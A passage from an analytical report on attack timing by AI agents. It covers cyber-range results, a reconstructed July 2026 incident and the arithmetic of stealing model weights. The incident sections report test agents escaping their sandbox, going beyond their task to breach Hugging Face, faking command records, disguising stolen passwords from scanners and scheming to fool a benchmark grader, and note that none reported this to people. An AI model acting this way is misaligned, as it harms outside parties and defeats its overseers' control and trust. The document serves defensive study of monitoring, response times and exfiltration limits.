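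| 72 minutes | Foothold to data theft, fastest quarter | Unit 42's clients, 2025 |
| 14 days | First intrusion to discovery, median | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |

An engineer who gets a clear alarm when the attacker gains a foothold, and needs 15 minutes to respond, will stop the average criminal 14 minutes before they would reach a second machine. If the alarm comes 15 minutes late, the engineer will miss that move but can still prevent the theft in most cases. No engineer could respond in time in the 27-second case. Judging by Mandiant's figure, the victim of a typical serious intrusion does not find out for two weeks, so cutting the attacker's time from 72 minutes to seven would make little difference to that victim.

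### How long AI-run intrusions take

People ran most of the attacks in these figures, although many used automated tools and some used AI. Separate figures for AI-run intrusions are scarce. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that AI had increased attackers' speed, scale and persistence, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses. It did not say how long the attacks took.

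In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work. At its busiest the model made several requests a second. Yet in Anthropic's example of a database theft, the model took two to six hours to search a victim's data and sort out what was valuable, and a human operator then spent five to 20 minutes approving what to take. Removing the operator would therefore have saved at most 20 minutes. The model also overstated its successes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

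The speed of a break-in depends on the step. Logging in with a working password takes seconds, as does deleting something or moving to a second machine that accepts the same password. Exploring a small network or copying a modest database takes minutes. Copying 10 gigabytes of customer records over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 13 minutes, however fast the model is. Finding a route through a well-defended network takes hours, if the agent finds one at all, though a faster model shortens the search.

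An agent can skip the slow work of breaking in if it finds an exposed password. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. They included the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). In most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In timing, an attack on a network with exposed passwords is closer to the PocketOS case than to a break-in, because the agent doesn't need the hours an intruder would otherwise spend getting in.

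### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures break-ins by building simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", and giving a model a goal to pursue in them without human help.

Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The designers planted the weaknesses along the way, so a route certainly exists. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, up from 14 in its earlier study.

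That study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the oldest model, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best run reached step 22, which covered about six of the 14 hours of work an expert would need. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that makes no progress in its first hour may therefore still succeed if nobody interrupts it.

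In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten. The newer version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, while the best run in the earlier study completed only three steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones in a typical run, and that freely downloadable models were about seven months behind.

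AISI then built a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, the NCSC reviewed the design, and the work took five months. The designers planted no route in, so a model had to find one they had overlooked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in its title succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

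Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the elapsed times.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Defenders have more reason to worry about that run than about the median, because an attacker who can afford one attempt can probably afford twelve at once, for around $600 at the same rate, and needs only one to succeed. On a real network, twelve copies would also produce roughly twelve times as much detectable activity, so a patient attacker might prefer to send one.

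Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. In effect, they began with a foothold, so the 15.4 hours leave out most of the work of getting in from outside. But the security companies also start timing at about this point.

The results on the Zero Energy network don't show that AI is slower than criminals, who reach the data in 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases. Criminals choose their victims, and the quick cases are mostly the poorly defended ones. Many human intruders would have given up on Zero Energy and gone elsewhere. But it is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in and less to search through.

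### What the missing defenders do to the times

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Commenting on the April test, AISI had noted that models in its ranges were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts.

A model that doesn't need to hide can work at full speed. On a defended network, it would have to slow down, take quieter routes, or risk defenders shutting it out and forcing it to start again. In this respect, 15.4 hours underestimates how long a real attack on a similar network would take.

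Defenders need to know how many of those hours would remain after the first visible sign of an attack. A model that makes hundreds of failed attempts will usually leave traces. If a trace raised an alarm an hour into GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and an engineer took another hour to cut the model off, the model would still be more than three hours from finishing. If the first visible sign was the model copying the data out, the engineer would have only the minutes that the copying takes. It is unclear from the Zero Energy runs which case is more realistic, because AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection.

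*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on short exercises in attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%. Short exercises are only a rough guide to how a model would perform in a long attack, but these scores suggest that OpenAI's models have lately become better at getting through networks and hardly any better at avoiding detection. That would help only defenders who monitor their networks.

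Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's view that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model, which OpenAI gives to models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened", since Zero Energy followed many good practices but had nobody actively defending it. Against the best-defended networks, an agent may still need more time than its owner is willing to pay for. But AISI had also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

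## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about timing?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Both companies had monitoring software and security staff, and both later published detailed accounts, which give times for the defenders as well as the agents. Tests on the simulated networks measure only how fast the agents worked, because nobody was defending those networks.

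The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers, to test the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of them had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials. Agents given such tasks often looked for a way to cheat, and their search led them to other agents, then to the internet and into Hugging Face.

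### From the first message to the shutdown

The times below are in UTC, and most come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The entries for agents stopping on 12 July and losing access on 13 July come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The "package store" is an internal server from which the agents could install software.

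| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves a message in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal OpenAI team sees this happening |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator powers over the package store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the run continue |
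| 4–6 July | The package store breaks down under the agents' traffic, and staff rebuild it and close one security hole |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face passwords in public and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
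| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that ends the runs |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI locks away the weights of the main model and its relatives |
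| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model |

Someone at OpenAI first noticed a warning sign about 46 days before the first theft from Hugging Face. Staff had 14 days to act after the June alert, and three days and four and a half hours after the agents regained internet access. The message of 12 May, which somebody could have detected, came 60 days before the theft. After the theft, OpenAI's monitoring took another eight days to raise the alert that led staff to stop the runs.

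All of these intervals are far longer than the 15 minutes to an hour that a prepared engineer needs to stop a single agent. Even an unprepared company, which might take weeks to notice a rogue deployment on its own machines, could have acted within 46 days.

### The missed warnings

Around 26 May, the internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents on the internet when they shouldn't have been. Training and testing continued.

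On 27 June the monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other machines. Yet the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, which makes an alert easy to explain away.

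Stopping the run needlessly would only have delayed a test, so even a modest suspicion would have justified it.

Staff responded much more energetically to the breakdown of 4 July. They opened a security incident on 5 July after finding accounts and programs that agents had installed in the package store. They took the store offline and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also reported the flaw to the software's maker. As a response to a software break-in, this was quick and competent.

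But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed, or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. So staff closed the hole that agents had used to become administrators, and agents soon found another way out. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and OpenAI had paused some of its tests for part of that time.

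The lost weeks also made the agents harder to contain. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and part of that training took place while the message board and the unplanned internet access existed. In a later review of one of its training runs, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings for forbidden routes more often as training went on, and sometimes earned rewards for it. Rebuilding the store erased the old messages, but the model had probably already learned to look for such channels, and agents had a new message board working by the afternoon of 8 July.

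OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The company has since expanded the software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says this software would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day is enough time for a company that can stop a rogue deployment in hours. OpenAI's estimate may be right, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. Paging staff also helps only if they act, and the staff on call on 27 June had already received a warning and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, which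 addresses that failure more directly than better detection would.

### How quickly the agents formed a group

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board by the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

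The group formed over one evening and night. An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. When the first agent was running low on its computing budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more budget left. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments.

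Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the test's answers without doing the tasks. They could have handed these in and received full marks, because OpenAI's version did not check how they had got each answer. But they had read the research paper describing the test and expected the scoring software to check this, so they spent most of 9 and 10 July on schemes to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because agents hoped to find details of the scoring there.

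Most of the agents were busy with this detour for much of the three days between renewed internet access and the breach. An agent first asked the others for Hugging Face passwords at around 08:00 on 9 July. The first secrets came out less than 45 hours after that request, and 19 hours after an agent had found working passwords. An agent that had set out to attack Hugging Face from the start might have needed only one or two days after getting online.

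The attack also grew quickly once one agent had succeeded. Agents posted the first stolen passwords on the message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Locking out a few accounts early that morning would have been a fairly small job, but by the afternoon Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents that had divided the work among themselves.

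Wijk and colleagues report several limits on their access. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their material dates from 7 July or later. They could not run the research model themselves. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the timing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say they marked every place where it removed something important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

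They needed that much because there was far too much text for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and expect they missed others. They checked their counts of agents and messages against samples, so those counts are probably accurate to within a few percent. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

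The period they agreed on does not cover the first warning in May or the events of 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those, although OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

### Hugging Face's weekend

An agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 on a Saturday. By 04:38, a Hugging Face server had opened it and leaked some of the server's own passwords, the first secrets to leave the company in the attack. No person could have intervened in those three minutes.

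A company can recover from stolen passwords if it cancels them before anyone uses them for something worse. Hugging Face had eleven and a half hours to do that before the agents ran their first command on its servers. It had less time to protect its data, because the agents began downloading private datasets that same morning, and nobody can undo a download. They took private source code early on Monday, about 44 hours after they stole the first secrets.

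Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". A language model that sorts through its security records had picked out and connected the suspicious signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen over the weekend of the intrusion. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

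The agents acted more slowly than descriptions of "machine speed" suggest. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 actions that the company recovered from its records, covering 9 to 13 July and including the agents' earlier work on another company's servers. The recovered actions averaged fewer than three a minute, with a sharp peak on the Saturday. For much of the attack, an analyst who knew where to look could have read the commands as they came in.

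Reading the logs afterwards was a bigger job, because the actions were scattered across many short-lived machines and some were decoys. Hugging Face gave more than 17,000 recorded events to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline and listed the passwords the attackers had touched. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, since a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

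Faster analysis did not reveal who had attacked Hugging Face. By 16 July the company had closed the security holes, cancelled the stolen passwords and told the police, but it still did not know which model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Its staff had found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Identifying the attacker took a week from the lockout, and might have taken much longer if OpenAI had not found evidence of its own. But Hugging Face could defend itself before then, because the urgent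 measures were the same whoever was attacking.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

According to OpenAI's event table, the alert that finally led the company to stop the runs came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Time | Since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | The monitoring tool flags unusual requests from accounts connected with the package store |
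| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of a host machine, outside the container meant to confine them |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

Sabin gives a different order, in which control of the machine led to the secrets, but on either account the agents had done both within four hours of the alert. The secrets included passwords for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent that wanted to hide might have tried to use them to stop the tool from detecting it.

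This is the incident's best evidence for an automatic response. People were already working on the problem, but the agents still got much further in before anyone stopped them. A margin of two hours and 40 minutes may well be too short for a company that needs "hours" to respond.

An engineer with permission to stop the runs first and investigate afterwards could have taken a full hour and still ended them at about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Responders probably took so long because they had to work out what the alert meant. It concerned unusual account activity, and they had to trace it to an ExploitGym run before they knew what to switch off. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests by type across the whole company, so its staff probably had no quick way to do that in July.

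The agents of 19 July also had a head start because earlier agents had left material in the package store that could be used to make administrator passwords. Agents running on a different internal model found it and regained control. Most of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face had stopped a week before, so shutting down every running copy would not by itself have removed the danger. Responders also had to clean up what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 collections of files in the package store that had served as message boards.

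Shutting down the models took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version of a related model still running on its own machines and shut that down too. There was no sign that the model was trying to avoid being found.

### What would change the times

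Another company might have lost much less time. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's commentary, argues that the incident shows a failure of ordinary security practice more than a new AI ability. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but connected them all to one shared server that could reach the network, a mistake security engineers have known about for decades. The argument seems right about how the agents got out and the slow response. It is less convincing about what came afterwards, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and broke into a second company that had not made the same mistake.

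The agents also made little effort to hide from people, which gave OpenAI more warning than it could expect from a hostile system. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid human attention. The agents planned their cheating in plain words, and their traffic was so heavy that it broke the package store.

The agents often tried to get past automatic checks. Some disguised stolen passwords so that a scanner would not recognise them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run a command but the result was made up or the agent had run a different command. The ones the researchers found were small experiments aimed at the scoring software. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it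 gave the researchers. If agents can alter such records on a larger scale, people reading them could need much longer to understand an incident.

A company also can't count on one agent to report the others. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few held back from particular steps. Between three and six considered telling a person, but none did.

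A hostile agent would have reason to keep its traffic low and avoid writing down its plans, so the 46 days of warning could shrink to very little. It also wouldn't spend two days trying to fool an imaginary examiner. But staying quiet would probably slow it down, because the agents at OpenAI made much of their progress by sharing discoveries openly and trying many approaches at once.

The attack's length is uncertain for another reason. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They had not discussed running out of budget, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Nobody knows how much more the agents would have taken if they had all kept running through Sunday.

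## How long does it take to copy a frontier model out of a data centre?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took passwords, datasets and source code. One private file they downloaded was 731 megabytes, according to OpenAI. The weights of a leading AI model are far larger. A trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte (TB), nearly 1,400 times as much. Sending that much data takes a long time unless the connection is very fast, so a model's owners have more time to stop a theft than they would if someone were stealing a password.

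### The transfer

The time depends on two numbers:

transfer time = size in bits / usable bandwidth

A byte is eight bits, so 1 TB is 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) a second can send it in 80 seconds.

| Usable bandwidth | 125 GB (compressed copy) | 1 TB | 3.6 TB (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 10 seconds | 80 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 100 seconds | 13 minutes | 48 minutes |
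| 1 Gbit/s | 17 minutes | 2.2 hours | 8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.8 hours | 22 hours | 3.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 28 hours | 9 days | 33 days |

The compressed copy is the trillion-parameter model reduced to one bit per parameter. The larger model has 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. It comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as an example meant to resemble OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so all three columns are illustrative.

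The slowest point on the route limits the transfer speed. Large data centres have links of 100 Gbit/s or more, but if the computer at the other end can receive only 1 Gbit/s, the 1 TB copy takes over two hours.

### What has to happen before the transfer

An agent doesn't normally have access to its own weights. The model runs on specialised servers, and the agent's commands run on a separate computer that holds only the files for its task. In a test transcript in *Propensity Inference* (2026), a model that had decided to extract its weights listed the files in its folder and found three security reports.

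To get any further, an agent would have to break into better-protected machines. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network, and a company's store of weights could be easier or harder to reach than that network. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an employee who wants access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires. An agent can't touch a physical key, but the servers that run the model have to hold its weights in usable form all the time, so the approval procedure can't be the only protection.

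The copy also has to be stored somewhere, but finding a place probably adds little time. In July the agents used an exposed password to store files in a stranger's account at an outside company, and kept using the account for four days.

Each of these steps can leave traces, and an alarm at any of them would give people more time than the table allows.

### How low a limit on outgoing traffic can go

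A company can deliberately slow the transfer. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that leaves the servers running a model. If the cap is low enough, an attacker who completely controls those servers still can't get the weights out in a useful time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. If a thief can use 100 GB of the cap each day, taking 1 TB requires at least ten days, even if the cables could carry it in 80 seconds.

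The cap has to cover the whole site, because small allowances for thousands of servers add up to a large one. It also has to leave room for normal traffic to the company's customers. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data a service with 100 million daily users sends out, assuming the average user receives ten pages of text a day. The last column below assumes that the company sets its cap 10% above normal output and that a thief uses all of that margin.

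| What the average user receives each day | Total output per day | Time for 1 TB to leave within a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 3 TB | 3.3 days |
| The same, plus one image | 153 TB | 1.6 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | about 3,000 TB | 5 minutes |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | about 116,000 TB | 7 seconds |

So a cap is useful for a service that sends text but nearly useless for one that sends video. As a partial solution, Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and sound on separate servers. The machines that hold the language model then send out only text, so the company can put a tight cap on them.

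Even the text figure is uncertain. Ten pages a day is probably too low for 2026, when many customers run coding agents that write all day. But a company usually spreads its customers over several data centres. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) puts the usual traffic of one data centre at hundreds of gigabytes a day. At 300 GB a day, copying out 1 TB would take more than three days even if the thief used the data centre's entire output.

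Companies could tighten the cap further by compressing their replies before sending them, since text compresses much better than weights. If compression shrank 3 TB of daily text to 300 GB (an invented figure), a 10% margin would be 30 GB a day, and copying out 1 TB would take 33 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, in which a weaker model writes the text that customers see and the stronger one only answers the weaker model's questions, in a limited number of bits.

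A research model has no customers, so its cap could be far lower than any of these. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model.

### What compression does to the limit

Compressing a model also makes it faster to steal, because a file a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the time to transfer. Companies already shrink models to a half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further, because the stolen copy can be repaired later with more training.

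Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to just over one bit per parameter, about a fourteenth of its original size, and then retrained it briefly. Its score on a standard multiple-choice test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights and the same retraining scored 25.6%, about the score expected from guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

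The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at one and a half bits per parameter, although it also got much less retraining. The paper's highest compression figure, a factor of 100 or more, comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers checked only how closely that model's compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the restored model worked. The compression factors are relative to two bytes per parameter, so a company that already stores its model at one byte per parameter would see half the reduction.

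Compressing a frontier model by a factor of 16 therefore seems possible, but nobody has shown it publicly. A cautious company would still assume it can be done when setting its limits.

The paper also estimates how long a theft would take if the thief had to stay unnoticed and could use only a small part of the service's normal output. On its assumptions, copying the 3.6 TB model out of a service that sends text and images would take about 118 days, or just under four days with 32-fold compression. On the same assumptions, copying it out of a text-only service would take about 16 years, or six months with that compression.

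Slowing the thief down helps only if somebody is looking. If defenders have a probability *p* of catching the theft on any given day, and it takes *T* days, then:

probability that the theft succeeds = (1 − *p*)^*T*

Brown and colleagues assume that *p*, the defenders' daily chance of detecting the theft, is 0.1%. The 118-day theft then still succeeds 89% of the time, so the cap achieves very little. If *p* were 5%, the 118-day theft would almost always fail, but the four-day theft would still succeed 83% of the time. A company therefore needs both a tight cap and good detection, and compression makes both less effective.

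The researchers also trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but the compressed file was only 3 to 10% larger.

### Checking the output

Even with a tight cap on outgoing data, a thief can hide stolen weights in the model's normal output. One simple check uses a second model to measure how surprising each outgoing message is, and flags anything that doesn't read like ordinary text. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, consider this an easy first defence that a capable attacker could beat, and propose a stricter one.

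A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each one partly at random. The random choices come from a starting number called a seed. If a separate, trusted server runs the same model on the same request with the same seed, it should choose nearly the same tokens. Small differences in how computers do arithmetic change a few, so the researchers measured how much variation this causes. A reply that differs by more than that may contain hidden data. Checking a finished reply takes much less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once.

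The check cut the share of the output that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5% on a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest tested. This slows theft by a factor of more than 200, so copying a 1 TB model out of a data centre that sends about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

The method guards against someone who has tampered with the server. It doesn't cover a model that gives its weights away as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same reply. That gap matters more for a rogue AI than for an outside thief. However, a model can't read its own weights just by running, so it would first need another way to read them.

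Rinberg and colleagues argue that stealing a model may not be worthwhile if the leak takes months or years, because the model will be out of date by the end. This is convincing for a commercial rival, especially since freely downloadable models were only about seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability in 2026. It is less convincing for a rogue AI, which might care more about copying itself than about having the best model available.

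### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had put "preliminary" limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. These systems can automatically block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker deep in its systems. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Partners that run its models must have equivalent protections.

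Anthropic has not said how low its limits are, so outsiders can't work out how many hours or days they would add. Its 2025 standard also does not cover some attackers, including governments that target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders". These insiders are people who have access to the systems that process weights, or can request it. An AI agent that does engineering work on those systems would have much the same access. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets even this standard, partly based on a different reading of the rules on insiders.

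OpenAI described its own changes in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. It locked away the weights of the research model and related models, then deleted the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. Its research machines can now connect only to a short list of approved outside destinations, and software monitors those connections for unusual volumes of data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also promised tighter control over access to weights in general. It gave no figures for its limits either.

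The July incident showed why an agent must not be able to change the limits. On 19 July, agents with administrator powers over part of OpenAI's research network used stolen passwords to set up new connection points in the company's cloud account, which may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. If the same administrator account controls both the servers and the traffic cap, an agent that takes over the account can remove the cap. OpenAI says that it now enforces its network restrictions with independent firewalls and has added controls to stop a compromised machine from opening new routes.

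### Can people act in time?

Whether people can respond before the copy finishes depends almost entirely on bandwidth. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to respond can't stop a transfer that takes 80 seconds, and would be two minutes too late to stop one that takes 13 minutes. At 1 Gbit/s, the same engineer could stop the transfer while most of the file was still in the data centre. At 10 Mbit/s, staff would also have time to discuss how to respond.

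On 19 July OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes from the first alert to begin stopping its agents. A 400 Mbit/s link, which is slow for a data centre, can carry 1 TB in that time. If the agents had reached the weights of a model of that size and had such a link to the outside, they could have finished copying them before OpenAI began stopping the agents.

A company can turn the calculation round and ask how much spare bandwidth it can afford to leave open:

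highest safe bandwidth = size in bits / response time

If a company can respond to a theft within an hour, it can stop a 1 TB model from being fully copied by keeping the bandwidth available to the thief below 2.2 Gbit/s. The limit falls to about 31 Mbit/s if the company needs three days to notice a problem, and to under 7 Mbit/s if it needs two weeks. If the thief could compress the model to 125 GB, each limit would have to be one-eighth as high. Text for 100 million users averages about 280 Mbit/s, so a company that takes two weeks to notice a problem would have to limit spare bandwidth to about 2% of normal traffic, or 0.3% to allow for compression. That precision is hard to achieve with a cap alone, which is a good reason to check the output as well and a better reason to detect problems sooner.

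An AI that has reached its weights could therefore steal them too fast for people to react, if the data centre has fast, open links. This is a strong reason to decide in advance how to respond. But a cap on traffic is simpler than an automatic gun like Phalanx, which has to tell a missile from a friendly aircraft within seconds. The cap applies to all traffic, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. It also does less harm when it goes wrong, since customers get slow replies on a busy day until somebody raises the limit. Automatic blocking of suspicious traffic does have to recognise an attack, and it will sometimes cut off real customers, but the company can reconnect them within minutes.

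Neither measure covers weights carried out on a hard drive, though an AI would need a person's help for that. Companies also have to send weights between their own data centres over fast links, so they need an exception for those transfers, and people should approve each one.

### After the copy is complete

A company cannot cancel stolen weights the way Hugging Face cancelled stolen passwords in July. Once a complete, readable copy is outside the company, changing the encryption keys protects only the copies the company still has. The company can ask a storage provider to delete the stolen file, but it must first find out where the file is, and whoever holds it can make another copy in minutes.

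Part of a model is worth much less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues also assume, so cutting the connection when 80% of the file has been copied may still prevent most of the damage. In an ordinary data theft, each customer record that leaves does some harm by itself.

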